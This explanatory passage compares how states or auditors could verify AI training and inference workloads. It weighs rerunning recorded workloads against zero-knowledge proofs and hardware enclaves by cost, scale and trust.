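Cankaya, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefers rerunning workloads until proofs mature, mainly for practical reasons. The system Cankaya wants is one that states could install on existing hardware within weeks or months, without relying on unvalidated technology. It should also handle many kinds of work, from training runs to forbidden uses of permitted models, under rules that could change quickly. Rerunning a recorded workload needs only the original software and data, while a proof system needs equations for every operation in the workload.

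Scale is another reason. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. A million FlashProve proofs at nine seconds each would take 104 GPUs a full day. A million reruns at an eighth of a second each would take fewer than two.

The case for proofs depends on who has to be convinced. A rerun in a sealed room convinces only people who trust the room, its guards and its machines. Xia and colleagues favour proofs because anybody can verify them without trusting particular hardware. A provider can publish its proofs for thousands of customers in many countries, but it can't invite each of them to inspect a sealed room.

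Scaramuzza and colleagues think full zero-knowledge audits are right for auditors who request evidence on demand, and lighter methods are better suited to a continuous stream of requests. An auditor who asks about one loan decision needs only one proof. At an R of 1,000, generating that proof takes as much compute as 1,000 ordinary requests, which is a small expense in a legal dispute.

For a daily audit, the choice depends mostly on whether the provider and its customers can agree on someone to hold the weights. If they can, that party should rerun several thousand requests a day, because reruns give a tighter bound for less money. If they can't, an enclave with a few proofs is cheaper than proofs alone, but proofs alone make sense for customers who won't rely on a chip maker. All of these audits can use the same registered model, daily commitment and random draw, so a provider can start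 with reruns and switch to proofs later without changing how it keeps records.
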